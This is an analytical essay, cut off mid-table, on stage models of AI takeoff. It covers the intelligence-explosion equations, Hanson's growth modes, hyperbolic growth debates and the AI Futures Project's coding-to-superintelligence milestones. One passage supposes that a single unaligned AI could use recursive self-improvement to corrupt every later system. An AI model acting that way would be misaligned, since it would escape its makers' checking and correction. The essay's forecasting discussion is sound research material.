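# Stage models of AI takeoff and how far individual decisions can upset them

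## What does a stage model of AI takeoff claim?

A stage model of artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff divides the path from today's AI to superintelligence into distinct phases in a set order, with a rule for when one phase ends and the next begins. Superintelligence means AI that substantially exceeds human ability in virtually every intellectual field. Takeoff is the part of the path in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The economist Walt Rostow had earlier used the word for a stage in the industrial growth of nations. No AI takeoff has finished, so every stage model is a forecast, and readers can judge it only by its reasoning and the accuracy of its early dates.

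### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Forecasters measure takeoff in at least two ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises his scale: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even that "slow" case means growth of about 19 percent a year. The two measures can classify the same events differently, because a laboratory might reach superintelligence in secret while the economy barely grew.

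The best-known reason to expect a short takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

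Current researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" without requiring an ultraintelligent machine at the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In their account, AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers at today's running costs, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

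Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on a contest between growing labour and ideas that get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, *A*, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where *E* is research labour, λ measures how much extra progress extra labour brings, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above one. Below one, progress fades.

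Chan and colleagues cite best estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but the 90 percent intervals for two of the subfields extend below one. The data also come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from more computing power. The formula leaves out shortages of computing power and training data, tasks that resist automation, and work that simply takes time. This evidence is consistent with an intelligence explosion but doesn't show that one is likely.

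The process underlying these stage models is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. Definitions vary widely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to everything from AI that helps a little while people do almost all the work to AI that does the whole job, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By this definition, RSI has already begun on a small scale; one of his examples is a more efficient method of multiplying matrices that AI found in 2022. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. That has not happened yet, and the company says it is not inevitable.

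Sceptics and believers agree that no intelligence explosion has happened yet. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats its absence, after sixty years and hundreds of billions of dollars, as a reason for doubt. Chan and colleagues, writing nine months later, accept that the productivity gains from automated research have not reached the necessary threshold, but think the newest systems are probably approaching it. They also acknowledge that nobody has a precise test for when an explosion has begun. Every stage model needs a test of this kind for each of its stages.

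### The parts of a stage model

A stage is a phase of development that differs in kind from those before and after it and begins when a stated condition is met. A complete stage model names its stages, orders them, and gives a criterion for entering each and a rule for the time between them.

A simple stage model has three stages. In human-led research, people write the code and run the experiments. In AI-assisted research, AI systems do much of that work while people direct it closely. In AI-led research, AI systems complete projects while people supervise only at a high level.

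Without criteria, we can tell very little from the stage names about which stage a company is in. Suppose AI-assisted research begins when AI writes half of a company's approved code, and AI-led research begins when AI completes half of its research and development with only high-level supervision. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues report, AI's share of approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to above 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed under high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. By these criteria, Anthropic is doing AI-assisted research. If the threshold for AI-led research were a quarter instead of half, the same work would have counted as AI-led by August.

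Researchers also disagree on what to measure. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor in China said one milestone would be a model that writes 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. A forecaster would watch for companies that keep their most advanced systems for internal use. A researcher at a large technology company would look for models that get better at judging research ideas in unfamiliar fields. Two of these are capabilities and one is a business decision, and they could appear years apart.

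The timing rule is the hardest part to supply. In June 2026 Anthropic published a timeline of its own development with five phases: building the first Claude, chatbots, coding agents, autonomous agents and "closing the loop", when Claude would continuously improve itself. The first four have dates or the label "today", while the last is marked "20XX?". The timeline names the phases and puts them in order, but it has no rule for when the most important one will begin.

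Chan and colleagues offer a rule for the period after AI takes over all AI research. With their average values of λ and β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The rule cannot hold for much longer, because even an endless series of doublings would take only about 19 months in total, at which point software quality would be infinite. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints rule this out.

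Progress may fall behind this schedule well before then, because the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, whereas a large training run can now take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. He argues that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and he expects the fastest period of progress to end when developers can't shorten it any further.

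Published stage models fall into three broad families. Growth-mode models, such as the economist Robin Hanson's, fit a series of steady growth rates to economic history and use the past jumps between them to estimate the next jump. Milestone models, such as that of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define levels of AI research ability and estimate how long AI will take to get from each level to the next. Narrative scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, describe one course of events from current systems to superhuman ones.

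### Four separate claims

A stage model can make four claims, and a reader who accepts one of them has no obligation to accept the rest.

| Claim | In the three-stage example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries: the stages are really distinct | Research changes in kind once AI leads it | AI's share of the work rises smoothly and nothing else happens at the line |
| Order: the sequence is fixed | Every developer passes through AI-assisted research before AI-led research | A developer skips the middle stage |
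| Timing: the dates are predictable | Forecasters can say in advance roughly when AI-led research will begin | The dates keep missing by wide margins |
| Outcome: the sequence runs whatever individuals choose | AI-led research arrives no matter what any person or firm decides | Somebody's decision prevents it |

Whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, shows how a stage model could be right that the boundaries are real but wrong in its other claims. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from a project that models debates about AI risk, gives it as a likely case of "missing gears", because an emulation that is 99 percent finished would presumably have far less than 99 percent of the abilities of a complete one. If AI-led research came about this way, the boundary would be extremely sharp. But the laboratory would have jumped there straight from human-led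 research, forecasters would have had no useful trend to extrapolate, and the project's funder could have cancelled it at any point.

Suppose instead that AI's share of research work rises gradually from 1 percent. It cannot reach 60 percent without passing 30, so AI-assisted research has to come before AI-led research. This order holds even though no particular percentage marks a break, the pace is erratic, and managers may decide to keep the share at 40 percent for good. This kind of claim about order is easy to make, because the forecaster has only divided a single scale into sections.

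Showing that one ability must come before a different one is harder, for instance that AI will master coding before research judgement. Anthropic's evidence fits that sequence, since the company finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals. But one company's experience with one line of models does not show that the abilities had to develop in that order.

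The timing claim can also be true by itself. Coding and research judgement might each improve along a steady trend, so that a forecaster dates both correctly, even though neither depends on the other and a different budget would have reversed their order. Nothing special has to happen on either date. The dates would hold only as long as developers kept up their spending, which makes this a conditional forecast. Anthropic likewise says that if the trend in task length holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks.

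The outcome claim does not depend on the others. For example, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes that if one type of human-level AI could not set off an intelligence explosion and another type could, somebody will eventually build the second type, provided it is possible to build. The order in which the two types are built does not affect the outcome. On this view, some developer eventually reaches AI-led research, whether suddenly or gradually, and whether in 2028 or in 2090. The model takes this as a premise and does not test it.

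Actual forecasts also combine claims about timing with claims about what would follow. *The Coming Technological Singularity* reproduces a passage in which Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. None was, so his timing was wrong, but his claim that an intelligence explosion would follow such a machine remains untested.

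Sarma and colleagues claim that three stages occur in order, but they make no claim about timing. The stages are the moment an AI capability first exists, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues warn readers not to assume that the gaps between stages will be the same for AI as for earlier technologies.

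### Where individual choice comes in

The outcome claim is about what people can change, and three further terms help in judging it.

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on events or choices that could easily have gone differently. If a couple met only because one of them missed a train, their marriage was highly contingent.

A process is path dependent when its early events make some later outcomes much more likely than others. For example, someone who buys a cordless drill will probably buy the same maker's saw a few years later, because the drill's battery fits it.

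Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing if a given person or firm had not. A bus driver is more replaceable than a solo singer, because a colleague can cover a sick driver's route with little effect on passengers, but a concert is cancelled if the singer loses her voice.

A choice that could easily have gone the other way may still change very little. If the head of the leading AI company refuses to let AI systems lead its research, but a rival goes ahead six months later, the refusal delays that stage by six months without changing the order of the stages or the outcome. Path dependence could make the delay matter much more. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement might allow a single unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, to corrupt every later system. It would then matter a great deal whose system came first and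 how carefully its makers had checked it.

The companies doing this work describe it as something people can still influence. Anthropic writes that what happens next depends on whether the trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does. Scientific American quoted the company as saying that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic also describes three possible futures. According to the summary in *RSI Is the New AGI*, it considers the most likely to be the one in which people keep control of AI research while AI speeds up the engineering. That future stops short of the last phase on Anthropic's timeline.

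Most forecasts are of little help to someone facing such a choice. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance gives them almost no idea whether a particular action would raise or lower that chance. A stage model that makes the outcome claim does imply an answer, which is that no individual's action would make a lasting difference. Anyone who drops that claim has to explain which of the boundaries, order, dates or destination a decision could change. Which of the four claims still holds when a few people can choose to speed up, stop or redirect the work?

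## Does economic history fall into discrete growth stages?

World economic growth has sped up enormously since prehistory, and some forecasters use that history as a guide to AI takeoff. They disagree about whether the speed-up happened in discrete stages. Some think growth jumped a few times from one steady rate to a much faster one, so the past jumps offer hints about the next. Others think growth has accelerated all along, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were fluctuations around a single trend.

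### Hanson's growth modes

Walt Rostow's stages described single nations. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson looked for stages in world output instead. He described two million years of output with a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a steady rate.

Nobody kept accounts of world output for nearly all of that time, so the figures are based on population. Until about two centuries ago, most people lived close to subsistence, and extra output mostly fed extra people. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) combined population estimates from the economist Michael Kremer with estimates of income per person. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with genetic estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points, each expressing world output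 as the number of people it could have kept alive.

His first model adds up several exponential terms:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term keeps its own doubling time of D years throughout. A fast-growing term that starts tiny makes no visible difference to the total for a long time, then comes to make up most of it. Suppose one savings account holds £1 million at 1 percent interest and another holds £1 at 10 percent. After a century the second account is still only about half a percent of the total, but after 162 years it is the larger one.

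Hanson's May 2000 draft fits a sum of four exponential terms to the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve of smoothly accelerating growth. One of the four terms is hard to interpret because it doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, a period that matches no familiar era. It seems to be there only because the sum would otherwise make the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

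Hanson therefore tried a second way of combining the terms, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

*x* is the old mode, *y* is the new one, and *a* sets how abruptly the new one takes over. If *a* is 1, the formula is the plain sum. If *a* is very large, output equals the larger of the two, and the switch is instant. As *a* falls towards zero, the change takes longer. A high value means that the new way of producing things replaces the old one, and a low value means that each helps the other. Three modes were now enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent.

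| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Doublings of output | *a* at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 so far | 0.094 |

Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so a sharp transition makes sense. The last row is stranger because an economy that doubles every 6.3 years grows by nearly 12 percent a year, a rate the world economy has never reached. To explain this, Hanson argued that the transition to industry was still under way and that the new mode would not overtake the old one until 2020. His preferred model treats the industrial revolution, the boundary most people would draw first, as a gradual change lasting centuries.

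We can roughly check the formula against growth since 2000. With the draft's figures, it gives world growth of about 5 percent a year in 2000, rising from there. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 percent a year.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that future jumps would resemble past ones. In the CES model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He added an earlier jump, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, a speed-up of about 150 times. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three factors gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

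The same method is much worse at predicting when the next mode will begin. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as the growth of brains, the date would be 2072. Counting the doublings slightly differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also refitted his models to the data up to 1900 and tested their forecasts for the twentieth century. Output actually rose by a factor of 37. The plain sum predicted 35, but his preferred CES model predicted only 22, because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rate estimates, and in the abstract of the final version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

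### How soon should a phase end?

Hanson's dates come from comparing the present phase with one past phase at a time. In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used the same history to calculate a probability. He took the lengths of the earlier phases from Hanson's paper, about 8.9 doublings of world output for hunting and about 7.5 for farming. The industrial phase is roughly 200 years old and has already lasted at least 10 doublings.

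Erdil assumed that a phase has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however long it has already run. The length of a phase then follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate λ (not the λ of the previous section). For someone who knows nothing about the rate, a common starting point is the Jeffreys prior, which here gives each possible rate a weight of 1/λ. A finished phase of *d* doublings multiplies the weight by λe^(−λd). The present phase multiplies it by e^(−10λ), because all we know is that it has survived for 10 doublings. Together these give a weight of λe^(−26.4λ), where 26.4 is the sum of 8.9, 7.5 and 10. Averaging the chance of surviving *t* more doublings over all the possible rates gives

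P(more than t further doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + t))²

The probability that the current phase lasts at least two more doublings is 0.86, which leaves a 14 percent chance that it ends sooner. The median is about 11 more doublings, which would take more than two centuries at the present pace of about one doubling every 20 years.

Many people who expect transformative AI think it will come much sooner, and Erdil's formula shows how much evidence they need. A 14 percent chance of a transition within two doublings is odds of about 1 to 6. For two doublings to be the median, the odds must be even, so the evidence needs a Bayes factor of about 6, meaning it must be about six times as likely if the transition comes that early as if it doesn't. Erdil thought the state of AI fitted a transition two to five doublings away better than a later one, but he judged that the evidence fell far short of that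 factor.

He wrote that several months before the release of ChatGPT, so his judgement of the evidence is out of date, but his arithmetic still holds. Somebody who now expects the transition within ten years, or half a doubling of world output, starts from a chance of under 4 percent and needs evidence that raises the odds by a factor of about 26. The history of output cannot be used to judge whether AI progress since 2022 is evidence that strong. The ordinary look of world growth today doesn't help the sceptic either. Erdil argued that in the two past cases nobody could have seen the change coming more than half a doubling ahead, which today means less than ten years.

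The result depends heavily on the assumption about how phases end. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, under which a phase that has already lasted a long time is likely to last a lot longer. The same calculation then gives only about a 5 percent chance that the current phase ends within two doublings, and the Bayes factor needed rises to about 20. The median time to the end of the phase becomes roughly 175 further doublings, which would multiply world output by more than 10^52. Erdil preferred the exponential version because growth on that scale may be physically impossible. That is a good reason, but it comes from physics, and he could not have chosen between the distributions using only two finished phases.

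### One accelerating curve

The rival model has no phases. It describes hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy:

dx/dt = x^(1+b)

Here *x* is output, in units chosen to keep the equation simple. Dividing both sides by *x* shows that the growth rate is x^b. If *b* is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Starting from x₀, the solution is

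x(t) = (x₀^(−b) − b·t)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(b·x₀^b), when output becomes infinite. Since x₀^b is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1/(*b* × the current growth rate). AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts *b* between about 0.5 and 0.75. At the lower value, an economy growing at 1 percent a year would reach infinite output in 200 years. Chan and colleagues' equation for fully automated AI research has the same form, which is why it also goes to infinity.

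Kremer supplied the best-known explanation in 1993. More people have more ideas, and since everyone can use the same idea at once, technology improves faster in a larger population. Better technology produces more food, and in a world near subsistence, more food supports more people, who have more ideas. Kremer fitted this model to a million years of population estimates. He also compared societies long isolated from one another to see whether those that started with more people had made faster technical progress.

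*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) had already run into the problem of a finite end date. It fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures and found that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was evidently a joke. But the growth rate of the world's population peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved, because richer families began to have fewer children. This broke the link in Kremer's loop between more output and more people. Believers in hyperbolic growth think AI could restore that link, since a richer world could build more AI workers even if it did not raise more children.

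Real growth has also been much less smooth than a hyperbola. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) adds random shocks to the equation. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so the effects build up over centuries. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model gives a *b* of 0.55 and a median date for infinite output of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not expect infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse.

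*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) simulates twenty histories, each starting from the real output of 10,000 BC. In one, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not done so by AD 5000. So even if the law of growth had been the same throughout, luck could have moved the takeoff by thousands of years.

The narrow range around 2047 comes from starting the projection in 2019. It also depends on the questionable choice to calculate expected growth from the economy's size, without regard to how fast it has grown lately. Without the shocks, reaching infinity in 28 years with a *b* of 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019. If growth instead starts at the 3.7 percent that the world averaged after 2000, the same formula gives a date in the late 2060s.

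Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and then forecasting the next output figure. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and all four since 1990 were low. If the shocks were random, the highs and lows should have been scattered. Three highs in a row suggest that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, as Roodman accepts. This is good evidence for a boundary between stages, especially since Roodman had set out to model growth without one.

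### Arguing over the fit

In the comments on his post, Erdil said that hyperbolic growth seemed obviously wrong to him, because income per person in the United States and Britain had grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries. A defender of the hyperbolic model replied that the steadiness of this growth was often overstated. British income per person roughly doubled between 1800 and 1900, from £2,300 to £4,900, and then rose fivefold to £24,400 by 2000, so the growth rate about doubled from one century to the next. A hyperbolic model would have predicted that the rate would quadruple, so it correctly predicted that growth would speed up but overestimated by how much.

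The defender's main complaint was that Hanson's CES model has too many free parameters, the numbers a modeller can adjust to make a curve fit. It has eight (a starting size and a doubling time for each of three modes, and a value of *a* for each of two transitions), while Roodman's has four. With that many, a close fit to 54 points is not very impressive, and the defender suspected that random draws from Roodman's model would look just as much like a series of modes. As a fairer test, he proposed fitting both models to history every hundred years and scoring their forecasts for the next hundred. He expected the hyperbolic model to win. Erdil sketched a phase model with only five parameters, but neither he nor the defender ran the test.

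British history was the most awkward evidence for Erdil. According to one set of estimates, the British economy grew by about 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2 percent a year from then until the early twentieth century. Growth of 0.6 percent doubles an economy in a little over a century, whereas other farming societies took more than a thousand years. Despite this faster growth, Erdil thought Britain had not entered the industrial phase by 1476, and he put the transition between the early seventeenth century and the end of the Napoleonic Wars. He had relied on a clear break in British income per person in the mid-seventeenth century, but later saw that total output had no such break and that the English Civil War might have distorted the figures.

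The slowdown in world growth since about 1960 is evidence against the hyperbolic model, which predicts that growth will keep accelerating. In a simple phase model, long stretches of steady growth are normal. But the slowdown is also evidence against Hanson's version, in which growth in the industrial mode should still have been accelerating towards 12 percent.

Erdil eventually conceded that the British figures favoured a smoother model and that the picture was less clear than he had thought. He still would not trust a hyperbolic model to predict whether growth was about to jump, which was the question he cared about. That seems fair, since a model can do well on average across ten thousand years and still do badly at the few moments when growth changes sharply.

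### The early figures

Both sides were fitting curves to estimates that may mean very little. Ben Garfinkel's review *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traced the estimates to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six sets of population estimates and describes the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. Hanson also called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

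Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, showed that an error of about two and a half times in a single guess, the population in AD 1, is enough to remove the evidence for acceleration before the industrial revolution. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC would have multiplied it by about 13,000 before AD 1, turning the 4 million people usually assumed at the start into more than 50 billion. Growth must therefore have been slower in the earlier period, which supports steady acceleration. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1700, the same calculation gives about a 60-fold increase before AD 1, to roughly 240 million, which is far more plausible.

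Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this continued an older trend. A single jump fits at least as well. When he fitted a curve to the population figures up to 1700, the range for *b* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Roodman objected that much of the review tests whether *b* equals 1, when any value above zero leads to infinite output. He was right that any value above zero is enough, but a range that includes zero doesn't establish that *b* is above it.

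*Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) also finds a change of regime, using population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. Population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years. The growth rate then gradually rose, and growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. The early estimates rest on the same kind of guesswork, so the paper can't settle the question, but it implies that hyperbolic growth is well supported for less than three centuries.

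Poor data also make the stage model less reliable, but they affect some estimates more than others. Hanson took his figures from De Long, who took his from Kremer. Erdil pointed out that the foraging phase might have begun around 200,000 BC instead of two million years ago. If it contained the same number of doublings, each took a tenth as long, and the jump from hunting to farming was about 25-fold instead of 250-fold. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of three months instead of ten days. Erdil's own calculation is much less sensitive to such errors because he counted doublings. An estimate of output that is wrong by a factor of two changes the count by only one, and the chance that the current stage will end within two doublings stays at about 14 percent.

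### Are two transitions enough?

Even perfect data would leave only two transitions. Brian Holtz, another commenter on Erdil's post, asked why anyone should expect them to belong to a series. He argued that the word "phase" suggests a single process with its own laws, like water freezing and boiling. "Epochs" or "periods" would have made readers less inclined to assume that farming and industry had a common cause, or that a third change would follow the same pattern. Holtz also noted that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom many people call naive, at least extrapolated from trends with dozens of data points each.

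Erdil agreed that his post did not contain enough evidence to justify the word. He used it because of more detailed history, such as the long stagnation of China and India. If a large population were enough for fast growth, those two countries should have led the world. A new way of producing things that started in one place and then spread would explain why they lagged. He dismissed Kurzweil's trends because they measure particular technologies rather than the whole economy. He also argued that every forecast relies on a model, including the assumption that growth will stay at 3 percent, which the last ten thousand years contradict.

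That last reply is a good defence of making the calculation, but it doesn't answer Holtz. A forecaster with nothing better may reasonably use two transitions as a rough guide to how often such transitions happen. But it doesn't follow that the two were of the same kind, which Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks depends on.

A better argument for real boundaries between stages would explain what changed at each one. Christiano accepted that farming could have created such a boundary. Farmed food, unlike foraged food, can increase with the population, so growth might have jumped once people got more of their food from farming than from foraging. For industry, Garfinkel listed seven differences between modern and earlier economies, including fossil fuels, mass education, faster transport and organised research. Christiano replied that such a long list counts against a sharp boundary, because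 seven causes that vary independently would produce a gradual rise in growth.

Garfinkel answered that the causes were linked. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that growing trade raised English wages, that high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and that the machines led to organised research. If Allen is right, the boundary is real, but it depended on conditions in one country that could easily have been different.

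### What this means for boundaries and dates

The industrial revolution is a good candidate for a boundary between stages, since Roodman's model couldn't explain it as random variation and nobody disputes that growth rose. But by Erdil's own dating, the transition in Britain took about two centuries, and no one living through it could have named the year when one stage ended and the next began. The case for counting farming as a boundary rests more on the argument about food than on the figures, and the radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel collected suggest that growth accelerated separately in different regions. Two such boundaries are enough to show that growth rates can change enormously, but too few to show that history moves through a regular series of stages.

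The historical record is a poor guide to when a takeoff might happen. Hanson's method gives dates from 1976 to 2120, and the hyperbolic model's dates are no more stable. AI Impacts found that the model's date for infinite output depended on which period was extrapolated. Growth between 500 and 1000 pointed to about 2100, while growth between 1300 and 1950 pointed to the later twentieth century. Erdil's 14 percent is more useful because it is a starting probability rather than a date. It is too high to justify complacency about the next forty years, but anyone confident of a takeoff soon must have other reasons.

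Those reasons have to come from AI itself, because two million years of output figures don't identify the cause of the next acceleration. Erdil gave a 65 percent chance that AI would be the cause if an acceleration came within about a century. The choice between the two models also matters less than the argument over it might suggest because, as Roodman pointed out, a series of ever-faster modes leads to much the same place as a hyperbola. Nine doublings at two weeks each would take about four months, and a still faster mode could follow. The models differ mainly in how much warning they lead us to expect. If growth is hyperbolic, it should speed up visibly for decades beforehand, and it has not done so since 1960. If growth comes in modes, we would see ordinary growth this year whether the next mode was five years away or two hundred.

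## How do current models divide takeoff into milestones, and how have their dates held up?

Forecasters who expect AI to cause the next jump in growth estimate which parts of AI research will be automated first and how much that will speed up the rest. Some of the most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with several research supplements, including one forecast of when AI would take over coding and another of what would follow. In December 2025 the group replaced those two forecasts with a single model, the AI Futures Model. Its members have since moved their dates by years, first later and then earlier.

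### The milestones

The takeoff in *AI 2027* begins with the superhuman coder (SC). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) says an AI company has reached this milestone when it can use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the SC as it has human research engineers, with each copy doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) adds three more milestones that lead from coding to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps these milestones, makes the earlier ones easier to reach and adds one for general expertise.

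| Level | *AI 2027* | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman coder (SC): far outperforms the best engineer, at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers | Automated coder (AC): can replace the company's whole coding staff |
| AI research | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): does the best researcher's job, at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers | SAR: can automate all AI research, with judgement equal to the best researcher's |
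| Far beyond human researchers | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | Much the same, without the requirement for speed and numbers |
| General expertise | No separate milestone | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median professional, at every cognitive task | The same, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

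*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a simpler test for an automated coder: the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test for a SAR is similar but replaces the engineers with the world's best human researchers. For TED-AI, the model requires a system that could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation.

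Some of the milestones are ordered by definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a superhuman coder cannot arrive after an AI that does all AI research, because coding is part of that research. The December model goes further and counts an AI as a SAR only if it also counts as an automated coder, so a system with brilliant ideas for experiments but poor coding skills would be neither. Lifland and Jurkovic also ordered the steps leading to a superhuman coder by definition. They started from near-perfect scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scoring, and listed seven remaining gaps. The milestone for each gap keeps the requirements of the previous one and adds a difficulty, such as working without ready-made tests, so no AI can pass them out of order.

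The forecasters expect AI to master coding well before research taste, which means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI can learn from a vast amount of existing code, and it's much easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. But they could be wrong about the gap, and they gave a 15 percent chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one, merging two of the milestones. The place of TED-AI is even less certain, because the model converts research ability into general ability by a method that the AI Futures Project calls very rough.

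### From years of human work to calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long a company that has just built a superhuman coder would take to reach the next milestone if its researchers couldn't use the coder and had no extra staff or computing power. They then estimate the progress multiplier, the number of weeks of research without AI that would match one week with it. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives the calendar time. They leave out growth in computing power because a company can use better software in its next AI almost at once, whereas better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity.

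They considered four possibilities for the gap between SC and SAR. The first, with a 15 percent chance, is that there is no gap. The second, at 25 percent, is that the company only has to design new training exercises, which would take its researchers about two years. The third, at 30 percent, is that the training would also need much more computing power unless researchers found more efficient methods, which would take about five years. The fourth, also at 30 percent, is that the company needs a scientific advance. They guessed that this would take about five years too, partly because game-playing AI systems had overcome many similar obstacles within a decade. Excluding the first possibility, they settled on a median of four years.

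The first multiplier is also largely a judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an SC would speed up coding about 100 times but research as a whole only 5 times, since people would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. If faster coding were the only change, research would speed up 5 times only if coding took up about 80 percent of research time. They also expect companies to become more flexible in allocating resources among projects, so the estimate depends partly on how much that would help.

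A simplified baseline shows how the method works. Its first gap and first two multipliers come from the published forecast, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Human-only years | Progress multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| SAR to SIAR | 8 | 25 | 0.32 |
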